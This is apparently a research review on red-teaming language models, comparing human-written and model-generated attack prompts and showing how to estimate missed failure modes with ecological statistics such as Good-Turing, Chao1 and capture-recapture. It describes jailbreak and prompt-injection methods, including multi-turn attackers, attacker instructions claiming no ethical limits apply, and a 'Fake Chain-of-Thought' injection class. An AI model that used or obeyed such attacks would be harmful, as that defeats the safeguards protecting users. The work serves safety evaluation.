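*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, May 2025) combined prompts from five safety benchmarks and clustered them by meaning. It embedded each prompt, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and ran k-means on the result. Six clusters fitted best, and GPT-4's labels for them included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

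Prompts from GretelAI concentrated on privacy, and those from WildGuardMix on self-harm. Prompts in these two benchmarks were also much longer, with median lengths above 700 characters, compared with medians between 55 and 136 for AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate.

Bennion and colleagues did not set out to compare human and model authors and do not divide the five benchmarks that way, so the long prompts are not necessarily the generated ones. They describe WildGuardMix as a mixture of human and synthetic data, and GretelAI as a project about generating synthetic data. They don't say who wrote the prompts in AEGIS 2.0 and AILuminate. *AutoRed* labels BeaverTails as human red teaming, but it gives the same label to sets that models wrote. So none of the five is clearly human-written, and the differences between them could come from their purposes as easily as from their authors.

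The clusters are also less distinct than they look on the map. Their silhouette score was 0.47, and UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Attack length may have affected the clustering too, since Tava found that longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings.

### Human sets depend on who writes them and what they are told

A human-written set is rarely a sample of what attackers or ordinary users would type. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. People wrote 70 of them by hand, but most of these were written by the researchers who published them. A much smaller share came from crowdworkers or competitors talking to a model. Of the 144 datasets, 113 were only in English.

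Röttger and colleagues found that fully generated datasets vary in size and scope much as human-written ones do. For example, a set of 200 harmful questions written by GPT-3.5 resembles the human-written SimpleSafetyTests. This is a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a researcher and a model asked to list harmful requests are both likely to write short, explicit questions about well-known dangers.

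When testers choose freely what to attack, they tend to go for what is familiar or easy. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to prevent this by giving people structured instructions. They recruited 225 testers, who held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, with an average of about 16 turns each. For every conversation, a program filled in a template with random values. The instruction could set:

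- the safety rule to make the model break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as entertainment or a search for information
- the demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

The tester chose the topic but had to commit to it before starting.

The team then compared the STAR conversations with three other sources. Anthropic's 2022 collection came from people given the open-ended task of making the AI behave badly. The second source was a public exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON, and the third was conversations in which real users had flagged a reply as undesirable. The team took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them all into 20 clusters.

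The last column measures how widely the conversations were spread over the clusters. It is the exponential of the cluster entropy, calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Largest cluster | Its share | Effective number of clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 10.7 |
| DEF CON | Refusals and questions about AI training | 18% | 12.7 |
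| STAR | Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 9.8 |
| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations | 30% | 11.4 |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that structured instructions give more control over what people test without making the conversations cluster more. The evidence for greater control is clear. About half of the STAR conversations fall into the three clusters on bias, racism and hate, as intended, compared with 15% of Anthropic's. Three clusters on crime, malicious acts, and drugs and explosives hold 45% of Anthropic's conversations but only 7% of STAR's. The claim about clustering is less secure because STAR has the lowest effective number of the four, although the differences are modest and another choice of clusters might change the order.

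Human-written sets can thus differ widely in the harms they test. If a generated set has far fewer prompts about crime than Anthropic's collection, the difference may not be due to generation, since STAR, which people wrote, also has far fewer. None of the three red-teaming collections closely matches the conversations that users flagged. Advice and recommendations make up 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than about 1% of any of the three collections.

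These clusters describe whole conversations, including the model's replies, so the counts are a rough guide to what the testers wrote. The cluster of refusals partly reflects how the target models behaved, and each collection tested different models.

Recruitment also affected the STAR set, which was meant to have equal numbers of attacks on different combinations of race and gender. It has fewer conversations about some groups, such as Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team couldn't recruit enough people for those groups. Testers who belonged to the group under attack were not significantly more successful than others. Group membership made more difference among raters. Those from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters.

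People and models also receive different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 automated ones. Instructions for agents usually begin by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and often state that no ethical limits apply. Instructions for people usually begin with an objective, may suggest topics and strategies, and often list things that testers must not do. Comparing people with models therefore usually also means comparing two sets of instructions.

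To see how much this matters, the team took five instruction templates from real human exercises and had a model adapt each one to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instructions. The same attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts for each instruction, refined them with PAIR and sent them to five target models.

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, at 1.31. Adding detail to the instruction did not reliably raise the success rate, which was 18.3% when the instruction named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when it named a narrower type, and 17.3% when it added a specific example. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 14% to 5% as the instruction became more specific, probably because the attacker then asked about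 the dangers that the model was best at refusing.

Instructions with examples led to more successes than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), and instructions that defined the harm led to fewer than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). These two results are weaker evidence because they come from comparing five templates that also differed in many other ways.

The experiment used templates from human exercises but had no human participants. Feffer and colleagues measured the prompts' success rather than their diversity. Their results are a good reason to publish the instructions along with a prompt set, but they don't show whether people respond to framing as the attacker model did, or which instructions would produce the most varied set.

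### What the comparisons do not hold fixed

Many comparisons are unfair because the human and generated prompts were written for different models or at different times. The crowdworkers who wrote BAD were trying to provoke chatbots other than Gopher, whereas the small model that matched them was imitating questions that had already worked on Gopher. The human questions might have done better if their writers had been able to see Gopher's replies. Old prompts also become less effective when developers train new models to refuse them.

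AutoRed shows how several of these problems can combine. Its developers compared their harder set of generated prompts with four collections that they call human red teaming. Across eight target models, the generated prompts succeeded between 44% and 84% of the time, while none of the four collections exceeded 8% on any model. Language models wrote two of those collections, yet the developers suggest that human prompts are too simple in meaning. GPT-3.5 wrote HarmfulQ, the 200 questions that Röttger and colleagues mention, and ChatGPT wrote HarmfulQA, the 1,960 questions that Bhardwaj and Poria published.

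The prompts were also selected differently. The harder AutoRed set contains only prompts that received the top score from a model trained to predict which prompts would succeed. The collections it was compared with were not filtered this way, and most of their prompts are undisguised requests. A tester who kept only the best few per cent of human attacks would also get a high success rate. The gap therefore reflects selection and disguise at least as much as who wrote the prompts.

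Human editing may account for some of the quality of generated sets. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) presents a Bengali benchmark of 570 prompts written by Claude Opus 4.7, covering 114 harmful requests in five registers each. Native speakers reviewed every line for register, harm and cultural authenticity, and revised or discarded whatever failed. Readers therefore can't tell from the finished prompts how natural the model's Bengali was before editing, or how many kinds of prompt the reviewers removed.

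Newly collected human sets may include prompts written by chatbots, because crowdworkers can now ask a chatbot to write for them. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected this had happened in their pilot. Older collections such as BAD are less likely to include such prompts, but they predate most of the attacks that matter today.

No published study appears to have made a clean comparison of attack prompts written by people and by models. Such a comparison would give both groups the same instructions, target and number of attempts, and would measure the prompts before anyone edited or filtered them. The closest is a check in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), which studies what models do when a user asks for an innocent task, such as a routine edit, on a harmful text. To test whether synthetic texts could replace real ones, it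 had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts while keeping the meaning as close as possible to the original. OpenAI's moderation classifier still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and the target models' behaviour did not differ significantly between those rewrites and the originals.

This design removes differences in topic, number and target, and the result suggests that a model's phrasing alone may not change the outcome much. But 184 pairs may be too few to detect a small effect, and the comparison leaves out the 16 rewrites that were no longer harmful. The posts were also material for a task, not attempts to get past a safeguard, where phrasing probably matters more. Because the models had to keep each post's meaning, the comparison also cannot show whether they would choose the same subjects as people when writing from scratch.

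## Do generated sets miss failures that people find?

Generated sets and people each find some failures that the other misses. No published study of attack prompts appears to measure both gaps fairly. Most studies compare success rates rather than the failure modes each side found. They also tend to give one side more attempts, longer conversations or better access to the target.

### What a fair comparison would need

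In a fair comparison, people and an attacker model would test the same version of the same target, under the same rules and with equal effort. Researchers would pool the failures, remove any sign of who found them, ask judges to sort them into failure modes, and then count the modes that only one side found.

If H is the set of modes that people find and G is the set that the generated prompts find, two rates summarise the result:

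miss rate of the generated set = (modes in H but not in G) / (modes in H)

miss rate of the people = (modes in G but not in H) / (modes in G)

Suppose the library's human testers find that the chatbot gives away book endings to anyone who mentions an essay and to anyone who writes in Welsh. An attacker model also finds the essay failure, plus two others involving loan records and instructions hidden in book reviews. The generated set misses one of the testers' two failures (50%), and the testers miss two of the attacker's three (67%).

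Equal effort is hard to define when comparing people with models. A person might write 20 prompts in an hour while a model writes 20,000, so matching them on hours is a very different test from matching them on attempts. Researchers could avoid choosing by reporting how many failure modes people and models each found at several levels of cost.

The miss rates also need a baseline, because two teams of people would miss some of each other's findings too. If each team has an independent 50% chance of finding any given failure mode, each will miss about half of what the other finds. Researchers could split the human testers into two groups, split the generated prompts into two sets, and check whether people and models miss more of each other's findings than two groups of the same kind do.

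Automated judges can flag failures that aren't real, so whichever set of prompts produces more false alarms will seem to find more weaknesses unless people check the failures. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models behave as their documentation claims, people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that an automated judge had flagged. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attack system that competed in a tournament against five defended models. An automated tool awarded most of the successes, and human judges awarded none against one of the defenders.

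### A two-way count from network security

The closest example of this design comes from penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a computer network with its owner's permission. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired those with similar experience. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use a coding agent (Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), and the other could not use any language model.

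The researchers checked the reported weaknesses against recordings of the tests, removed repeats and put the rest into one catalogue of 128 findings. They also ran the agent once on its own. The last row of the table follows from the published totals.

| Who found it | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Both groups of people | 46 |
| Only people with the agent | 58 |
| Only people without it | 16 |
| Only the agent working alone | 8 |

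The assisted group missed 16 of the unassisted group's 62 findings (26%), and the unassisted group missed 58 of the assisted group's 104 (56%). Of the 16 that the assisted group missed, ten were high severity and one was critical. A second unassisted group would probably have missed some of these too, but the study didn't include one for comparison.

The agent working alone made 22 findings, about four times as many as the average unassisted person. However, it never got beyond the outer part of the network, while three of the 20 unassisted people and 13 of the 20 assisted people did. Eight of its findings were unique to it, so at most 14 could overlap with the unassisted group's 62, and it missed at least 48 of those. Comparing one run of an agent with the combined work of 20 people is not a comparison of equal effort, but it shows that a tester can find more than the average person and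 still miss most of what a group finds.

Yu and colleagues also observed that the assisted testers' attack paths tended to converge because they all used the same model, and that people could intervene to redirect the search. The study doesn't show how often the same thing happens with attack prompts. A weakness in a network is usually easier to identify and count than a failure mode of a language model, and the assisted group's results came from people and a model working together.

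### Expert testers against six automated attacks

The best-known evidence that automated attacks miss failures comes from Li and colleagues, whose human testers often succeeded against the defended model CYGNET. They also tested three open defences, RR, LAT and DERTA, each applied to Llama-3-8B-instruct. The human testers and six automated attacks targeted the same 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the combined row, a behaviour counts if any of the six attacks drew it out.

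| Success rate | RR | LAT | DERTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| PAIR alone | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Zero-shot generation alone | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

People's success rate was about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the six attacks combined. Against LAT, people succeeded on 181 behaviours and the attacks on 24, so people succeeded on at least 157 behaviours where all six attacks failed. The same subtraction gives at least 104 such behaviours for RR and 47 for DERTA.

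The automated results were also a poor guide to where the weaknesses were. RR and LAT look about equally strong against the six attacks, but people broke LAT far more often than RR. Some categories of harm were harder for the automated attacks than for people. One was harassment and bullying, which has only 21 behaviours, and a developer who relied on the automated results could easily have put too little work into it.

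The people and the automated attacks had unequal resources. Up to three people independently tried to elicit each behaviour, for up to 30 minutes each, while the automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. The people could also hold a conversation with the model, and about 92% of their successful attacks took more than one message. But human testing cost orders of magnitude more, and two of the automated attacks used information from inside the model that the people couldn't see.

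Lenient judging is unlikely to explain the gap. A human attack counted only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all agreed that it had worked, while an automated attack needed only GPT-4o and one person to agree.

The human attacks were not entirely human either. One tester reported using another language model to write material for attacks on CYGNET.

Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior. The results are strong evidence that these six attacks missed a lot, but much weaker evidence about what language models could find if they were as free to hold a conversation as the human red teamers were.

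### Automated attackers that hold conversations

Later automated attackers could send more than one message. In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) trained small models to attack over three or four messages and adapt to the target's replies. These models reached success rates of 90% against Gemini-1.5-Pro and 70% against GPT-4o.

Against Llama-3-8B, however, the success rate was only about 30%. People had succeeded on 52% to 88% of behaviours against versions of that model with extra defences. The requests, judges and time limits differ, so these figures don't measure any remaining gap, but they suggest that longer conversations alone did not close it.

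*Siren* also drew on human ideas. People wrote a small number of conversations by hand, and a language model expanded them into the training data. The trained attacker could combine strategies it had only seen separately, so it went somewhat beyond its examples.

### A crowd against a search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, compares human and automated attacks more directly. The researchers held a public red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants and built an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks. The participants and the automated search both attempted prompt injection in the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a target model and a defence.

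At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%) and failed in the other nine.

Individual people did less well than the group. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. The search beat the other two, so it was about as good as a strong individual. Much of the human advantage probably came from having many people try.

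The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for each attempt. If each of 100 people has only a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the probability that somebody does is 99.4%. The search had one run per scenario, with up to 800 queries. If every scenario gave it a 69% chance, a second independent run would raise its total to about 90%. Some scenarios may have been out of its reach however often it ran, and the experiment can't separate these from bad luck.

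On a quick reading of the search's attacks, Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy. The attacks used many encodings, languages and formats, but all were already in the literature or on the internet. The researchers did not sort the search's and people's attacks blind, but their observation concerns the kind of variety that matters for coverage.

### When the trained attacker wins

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, had a large advantage over human red-teamers. In the test described in its announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red and the human red-teamers independently attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an existing prompt-injection competition, with scenarios different from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%.

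Differences in resources may explain part of the gap. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made, or specify whether a scenario counted as broken if only one person succeeded, as in the 2025 competition. If the 13% is an average over individuals, the group as a whole might have broken many more scenarios.

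Even so, this result makes it hard to argue that automated attackers generally succeed less often than people. The 2024 and 2025 comparisons tested weaker attackers, none of them trained at this scale.

### What success rates leave open

Published success rates put limits on how much each side missed. If people succeed in a share h of the scenarios and the automated attacker in a share a, then

share broken only by people: at least max(0, h − a), at most min(h, 1 − a)

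share broken only by the attacker: at least max(0, a − h), at most min(a, 1 − h)

| Test | Only people | Only automated attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench behaviours, RR | 43–52% | 0–8% |
| HarmBench behaviours, LAT | 65–75% | 0–10% |
| HarmBench behaviours, DERTA | 20–32% | 0–12% |
| 29 prompt-injection scenarios | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-Red's scenarios, GPT-5.1 | 0–13% | 71–84% |

GPT-Red could therefore have broken every scenario that people broke, or none of them. Researchers could replace these ranges with exact figures by publishing which scenarios each side broke.

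Exact figures would still be counts of scenarios, not failure modes. Suppose the library's testers treat ten novels as ten scenarios. People get the ending of every novel by writing in Welsh, and an attacker model gets every ending by mentioning an essay. Both have a success rate of 100%, but each has missed the failure mode the other found.

Counting scenarios can also overstate how many distinct failures only people find, because one weakness that only people know how to use could account for dozens of scenarios. The 157 behaviours that the six attacks missed against LAT could come from many failure modes or mostly from a general weakness to long conversations. In the second case, repairing that weakness might remove much of the human advantage.

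This problem gets worse when developers train a target on an attacker's output. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement, but most of the remaining failures are probably ones GPT-Red rarely finds. Testers would need a different kind of attacker, human or automated, to look for them.

### Hiding a category from the generator

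In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly whether generators find new kinds of failure. They targeted Perspective API, a classifier that detects toxic comments, using comments that people had labelled with five categories: identity attack, insult, obscenity, threat and sexually explicit content.

Each test hid one category of toxic comments. Every method received 25 toxic comments from the other categories and produced variations of them. A variation counted as a discovery if it both fooled the classifier and belonged to the hidden category, according to the language model PaLM 2.

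The table gives averages over the five hidden categories for three of the methods. WordNet replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Polyjuice rewrites comments with GPT-2, an early language model. In Discover-Adapt, PaLM 2 names other kinds of toxicity and then rewrites the comment to fit one of them.

| Method | Fools the classifier | In the hidden category | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
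| WordNet | 14% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Polyjuice | 44% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Discover-Adapt | 27% | 18% | 3.2% |

The language models fooled the classifier more often than synonym replacement did, but they were no better at reaching the hidden category. No method had a discovery rate above 5.4% for any category.

The figures for hidden categories are probably too high, especially for WordNet, because replacing words with synonyms should rarely turn a comment into a threat or an insult. PaLM 2, which assigned the categories, agreed with the human labels only 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the category. For insults, its error rate was about 24%, and it placed 24% of WordNet's variations in that category. If it made errors equally often on insults and other comments, it could have reached that figure even if none of the variations were insults. The apparent tie between the language models and the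 thesaurus may therefore reflect PaLM 2's errors more than how well the methods work.

The experiment also had no human testers, so it doesn't show that people would have found the hidden categories more often. Lal and colleagues say that some of the rewrites that defeated Discover-Adapt would be hard for human attackers too. The low rates do suggest that a generator working from known examples tends to write prompts similar to them.

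### Failures that people had not found

There was evidence by 2022 that people miss failures. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases in Gopher's replies that were most strongly associated with offence, and 37 of them never occur in the BAD conversations.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. As with the phrases in the questions, the generated set is much larger, which could explain part of the difference. A phrase could also be missing from BAD because the chatbots in those conversations didn't happen to use it. One kind of insult can appear in many noun phrases, so a new phrase isn't necessarily a new failure mode. A two-way comparison would also have to count the phrases associated with offence in BAD that never appeared in Gopher's replies.

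The size of the generated set did help with a different kind of failure. When the team searched the same half a million replies for text copied from Gopher's training data, they found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words, including 821 in which the copied passage occurred only once in the training data. Copying occurred in about 0.3% of replies, so a set of 2,598 questions would turn up only about nine cases. The crowdworkers had been trying to provoke offensive replies, so they had no reason to look for copied text.

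OpenAI has reported more recent examples. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company's trained attacker for the Atlas browser agent found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of direct prompt injection, which OpenAI named "Fake Chain-of-Thought". Attacks of this class reached success rates of more than 95% against GPT-5.1, according to the GPT-Red announcement.

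These examples are better evidence about failure modes than a success rate is, and they show that a trained attacker model can find things that an organised human campaign missed. But the Atlas attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. OpenAI also doesn't say how many new strategies the attacker found, or what its human testers found that the attacker missed.

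### What counted as automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, appears to favour automated testing but makes a different comparison. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges hosted by the firm Dreadnode. In most challenges, the user had to extract protected information from a language model or get around its restrictions.

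Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of user–challenge pairs and manual ones in 47.6%. A pair counts as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge, regardless of the number of attempts. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

"Automated" also doesn't mean that a language model wrote the prompts. The researchers inferred automation from signs such as the number and timing of requests, with help from a classifier and two language models. A person could write every prompt and use a script to send them. Of the 347 pairs counted as automated, 187 mixed automated and manual sessions. The mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time and the fully automated ones 76.9%. (The paper describes automation as used by 5.2% of users, but that figure matches the share of user–challenge pairs.)

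Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. This is partly because the initial rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Users who wrote scripts may also have been more skilled or determined. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to automate harder challenges, which complicates the comparison.

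The results for individual challenges come closer to showing what each method finds that the other misses. None of the roughly 17 users who worked manually on a challenge called deeptweak solved it, while about nine of the 16 who used automation did. All seven solutions to another challenge, squeeze3, were manual, but only about two users had tried automation on it. The deeptweak result is decent evidence that automation can find what manual testing misses, but it doesn't show whether the advantage came from the prompts themselves or from sending so many of them.

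### Building on human prompts

Testers can use both people and models. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) describes Seed2Harvest, a method for testing models that generate images. The work focuses on prompts that look harmless but lead to unsafe or biased images, often in ways that depend on culture and context.

The researchers identified strategies in 3,748 adversarial prompts written by people, using thematic analysis, which involves reading material closely and grouping recurring patterns. They then used these strategies to guide the expansion of human-written seed prompts. Without them, what counted as a subtle attack would have depended on the generator.

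Across three datasets, the expansion increased geographic and demographic coverage about 20-fold on average, while the prompts remained about as effective as the human ones. The wider coverage is useful because a model may handle a request about one group well and a similar request about another badly, and a small team of testers could not try every combination.

However, the factor of 20 refers to the places and groups the prompts cover, not to the kinds of failure they exposed. If every new prompt follows a strategy from the original 3,748, the expanded set can show where else a known kind of attack works but is unlikely to reveal a kind the human writers never tried. To find out how much the human seeds contributed, researchers could run a generator with the same budget but no seeds, then count the failure modes each set exposed.

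## Can we estimate what a prompt set has missed?

Testers can estimate how many new failure modes an attacker model would find if it kept running, even without a list of the target's failure modes. The number of modes found only once is a good guide to how many more it would find. But the estimate leaves out any failure that the attacker can't reach, however long it runs. To learn about those, testers need a second source of attacks.

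### From butterflies to software

The statistics come from ecology. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is the next butterfly to belong to a new species? This probability is the missing mass.
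- How many new species would a return trip of a given length find?
- How many species are there in total?

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program a huge number of generated inputs to find bugs. Each input is a specimen, and its species is the path it takes through the tested program's code. In red teaming, each successful attack would be a specimen, its failure mode would be its species, and the attacker model would be the net used to collect specimens.

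### Two estimates from the rare modes

Suppose a tester has n successful attacks. Let f₁ be the number of failure modes that appear exactly once among them, and f₂ the number that appear exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

We can see why by removing one success from the sample and checking whether its failure mode appears among the others. The mode will be missing only if it appeared once. If we do this for each of the n successes in turn, we find a "new" mode f₁ times.

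The Chao1 estimate gives a lower bound on the total number of modes. If S is the number found so far,

total modes ≥ S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

The last term estimates the number of unseen modes. If a rare mode appears a times on average in a sample of this size, its chances of appearing zero, one or two times are about e⁻ᵃ, ae⁻ᵃ and a²e⁻ᵃ/2. For K equally rare modes, f₁²/(2f₂) is then about Ke⁻ᵃ, which is the expected number unseen. If some modes are rarer than others, the expected number is higher, so the formula gives a minimum. (When f₂ is 0, the usual replacement for f₁²/(2f₂) is f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.)

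Suppose 200 successful attacks fall into 30 failure modes, of which 12 appeared once and six appeared twice. Then

missing mass ≈ 12/200 = 6%

unseen modes ≥ (199/200) × 12²/(2 × 6) ≈ 12

The target therefore has at least about 42 failure modes that this attacker can reach, and the tester has found at most about 71% of them. Finding another mode should take about 17 more successful prompts, or about 170 more prompts in total if one in ten succeeds.

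The tester can also estimate what a return trip would find. With f₀ for the estimated number of unseen modes, the expected number of new modes in m more successes is

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

Another 200 successes should reveal seven or eight more modes. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

All these figures are uncertain because they depend on a few rare modes. A common approximation for the standard error of the missing mass, √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, gives 2.4 percentage points here, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%. If the number of modes seen exactly twice had been four instead of six, the estimate of unseen modes would have been 18 instead of 12.

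The Chao1 minimum can also be far below the true number. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, of which three appear once and two appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. But the Chao1 minimum is only about two unseen meanings, while the assumed true number is 21, each with a probability of 1%.

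### How the estimates did on software

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library for a week. The last column gives the total number of paths, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Estimated share found | Implied total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 64 million | 4,944 | 77.6% | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 125 million | about 5,090 | 97.9% | 5,200 |
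| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 99.7% | 5,408 |

The estimates were useful but not exact. The one-day estimate implied that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths, but by the end of the week it had found about 190 more paths than the estimated total. The 12-hour estimate now looks too high, even though Chao1 is meant to give a minimum. Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias across six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each.

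Both formulas assume that each type has the same chance of turning up throughout the run. AFL breaks this assumption because it saves inputs that reached new paths and makes variations of them, so its chance of finding a particular error can rise over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive runs. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk that low. The paper also proposes new estimators that allow for the changing probabilities.

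Many automated red-teaming methods, including Rainbow Teaming and reinforcement learning, are adaptive in the same way. If the attacker is a trained model, testers can avoid the problem by freezing it and drawing a new sample of prompts. If the attacker is a search method, they could repeat the run several times and count how many runs found each failure mode.

Prompts from the same call to a model can cause a similar error. Eriksson points out that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so independence is a more plausible assumption for days of trapping than for single butterflies. Suppose an attacker writes 20 prompts per call, and one call produces three successful attacks in Welsh. If the tester counts prompts, the Welsh failure has appeared three times and doesn't count as rare, so the missing mass looks too small. Counting calls better reflects how close the attacker came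 to missing the failure, because it appeared in only one call.

### What the same attacker cannot reach

Even a perfect estimate would describe only what the same attacker could find. Böhme stresses that the statistics hold only within the fuzzer's search space, just as a survey with a net misses species small enough to slip through the mesh. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

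This makes the estimates most misleading for an attacker that has collapsed onto one strategy. Suppose the library's attacker model always mentions an essay, and 1,000 of its prompts get the chatbot to reveal an ending. They all trigger the same failure mode, so f₁ is 0, the estimated missing mass is 0% and the estimated total is one mode, even though the chatbot has three other failure modes. Another 10,000 prompts from this attacker would give the same estimates and make the tester more confident in them.

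A more varied attacker could easily look worse. If it found all four failure modes, but two of them only once, its estimated missing mass would be above zero. Comparing how complete their prompt sets appear to be is therefore a poor way to choose between attackers.

The estimate also applies only to some real attackers. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Good-Turing can estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. A low missing mass doesn't show that an attacker who works differently would find few new failures. It also doesn't mean that the remaining failures are minor, because the formula weights each failure mode by how often the attacker triggers it, not by how much harm it could do.

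### Deciding what counts as one mode

The estimate depends on how testers group attacks into failure modes. The estimated missing mass is 100% if they treat every attack as a separate mode, because each mode then appears only once, and 0% if they put all the attacks into one mode. A fuzzer identifies paths by a fixed rule, but testers usually have to group failures by clustering embeddings or asking a judge. A slightly different threshold can create or remove many of the modes that appear only once.

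Mistakes by the judge can badly distort these estimates because they often look like rare modes. Suppose six of the 12 modes that appeared once in the worked example were false alarms. Without them, the estimated missing mass falls from 6% to about 3%, and the estimated minimum number of unseen modes falls from 12 to three.

In a test by Snyk (2026), a security company, Claude reviewed the same code for vulnerabilities five times with the same instructions. Of 161 distinct findings that were not on a reference list from Snyk's own scanner, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. If these findings are real, the 80 suggest that further runs would uncover many more vulnerabilities, but if most are errors, further runs would mainly uncover more errors. Testers should therefore have people check the rare failures before estimating how many others were missed.

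### Comparing two sources

A second source of attacks can reveal failures that the first can't. Ecologists also use a second sample to estimate what the first missed, with a method called capture-recapture. A 2015 column from USENIX, a computing association, explains it with the example of catching some frogs in a pond, marking and releasing them, then catching some more and seeing how many have marks.

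Suppose people find 40 failure modes, an attacker model finds 60, and 20 are on both lists. The model found half of the people's modes. If it also found half of all the modes there are, the total is 120. In general,

total ≈ (modes on list 1 × modes on list 2) / (modes on both lists)

= 40 × 60 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different modes between them, so about 40 remain unseen. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 118 modes, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 146.

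The weak point is the assumption that the model is as likely to find a failure mode that people missed as one they found. People and the model will probably both find the easy ones. The table shows a target with 200 failure modes that would produce the same lists.

| | Easy modes | Hard modes | All modes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| People find | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Model finds | 30 | 30 | 60 |
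| Both find | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 50 | 150 | 120 |

The formula gives the right answer when applied separately to the easy modes and the hard modes, but when applied to both together it gives an estimate of 40 unseen modes when there are really 120. Separate estimates would solve the problem, but only if the tester could tell the easy modes from the hard ones.

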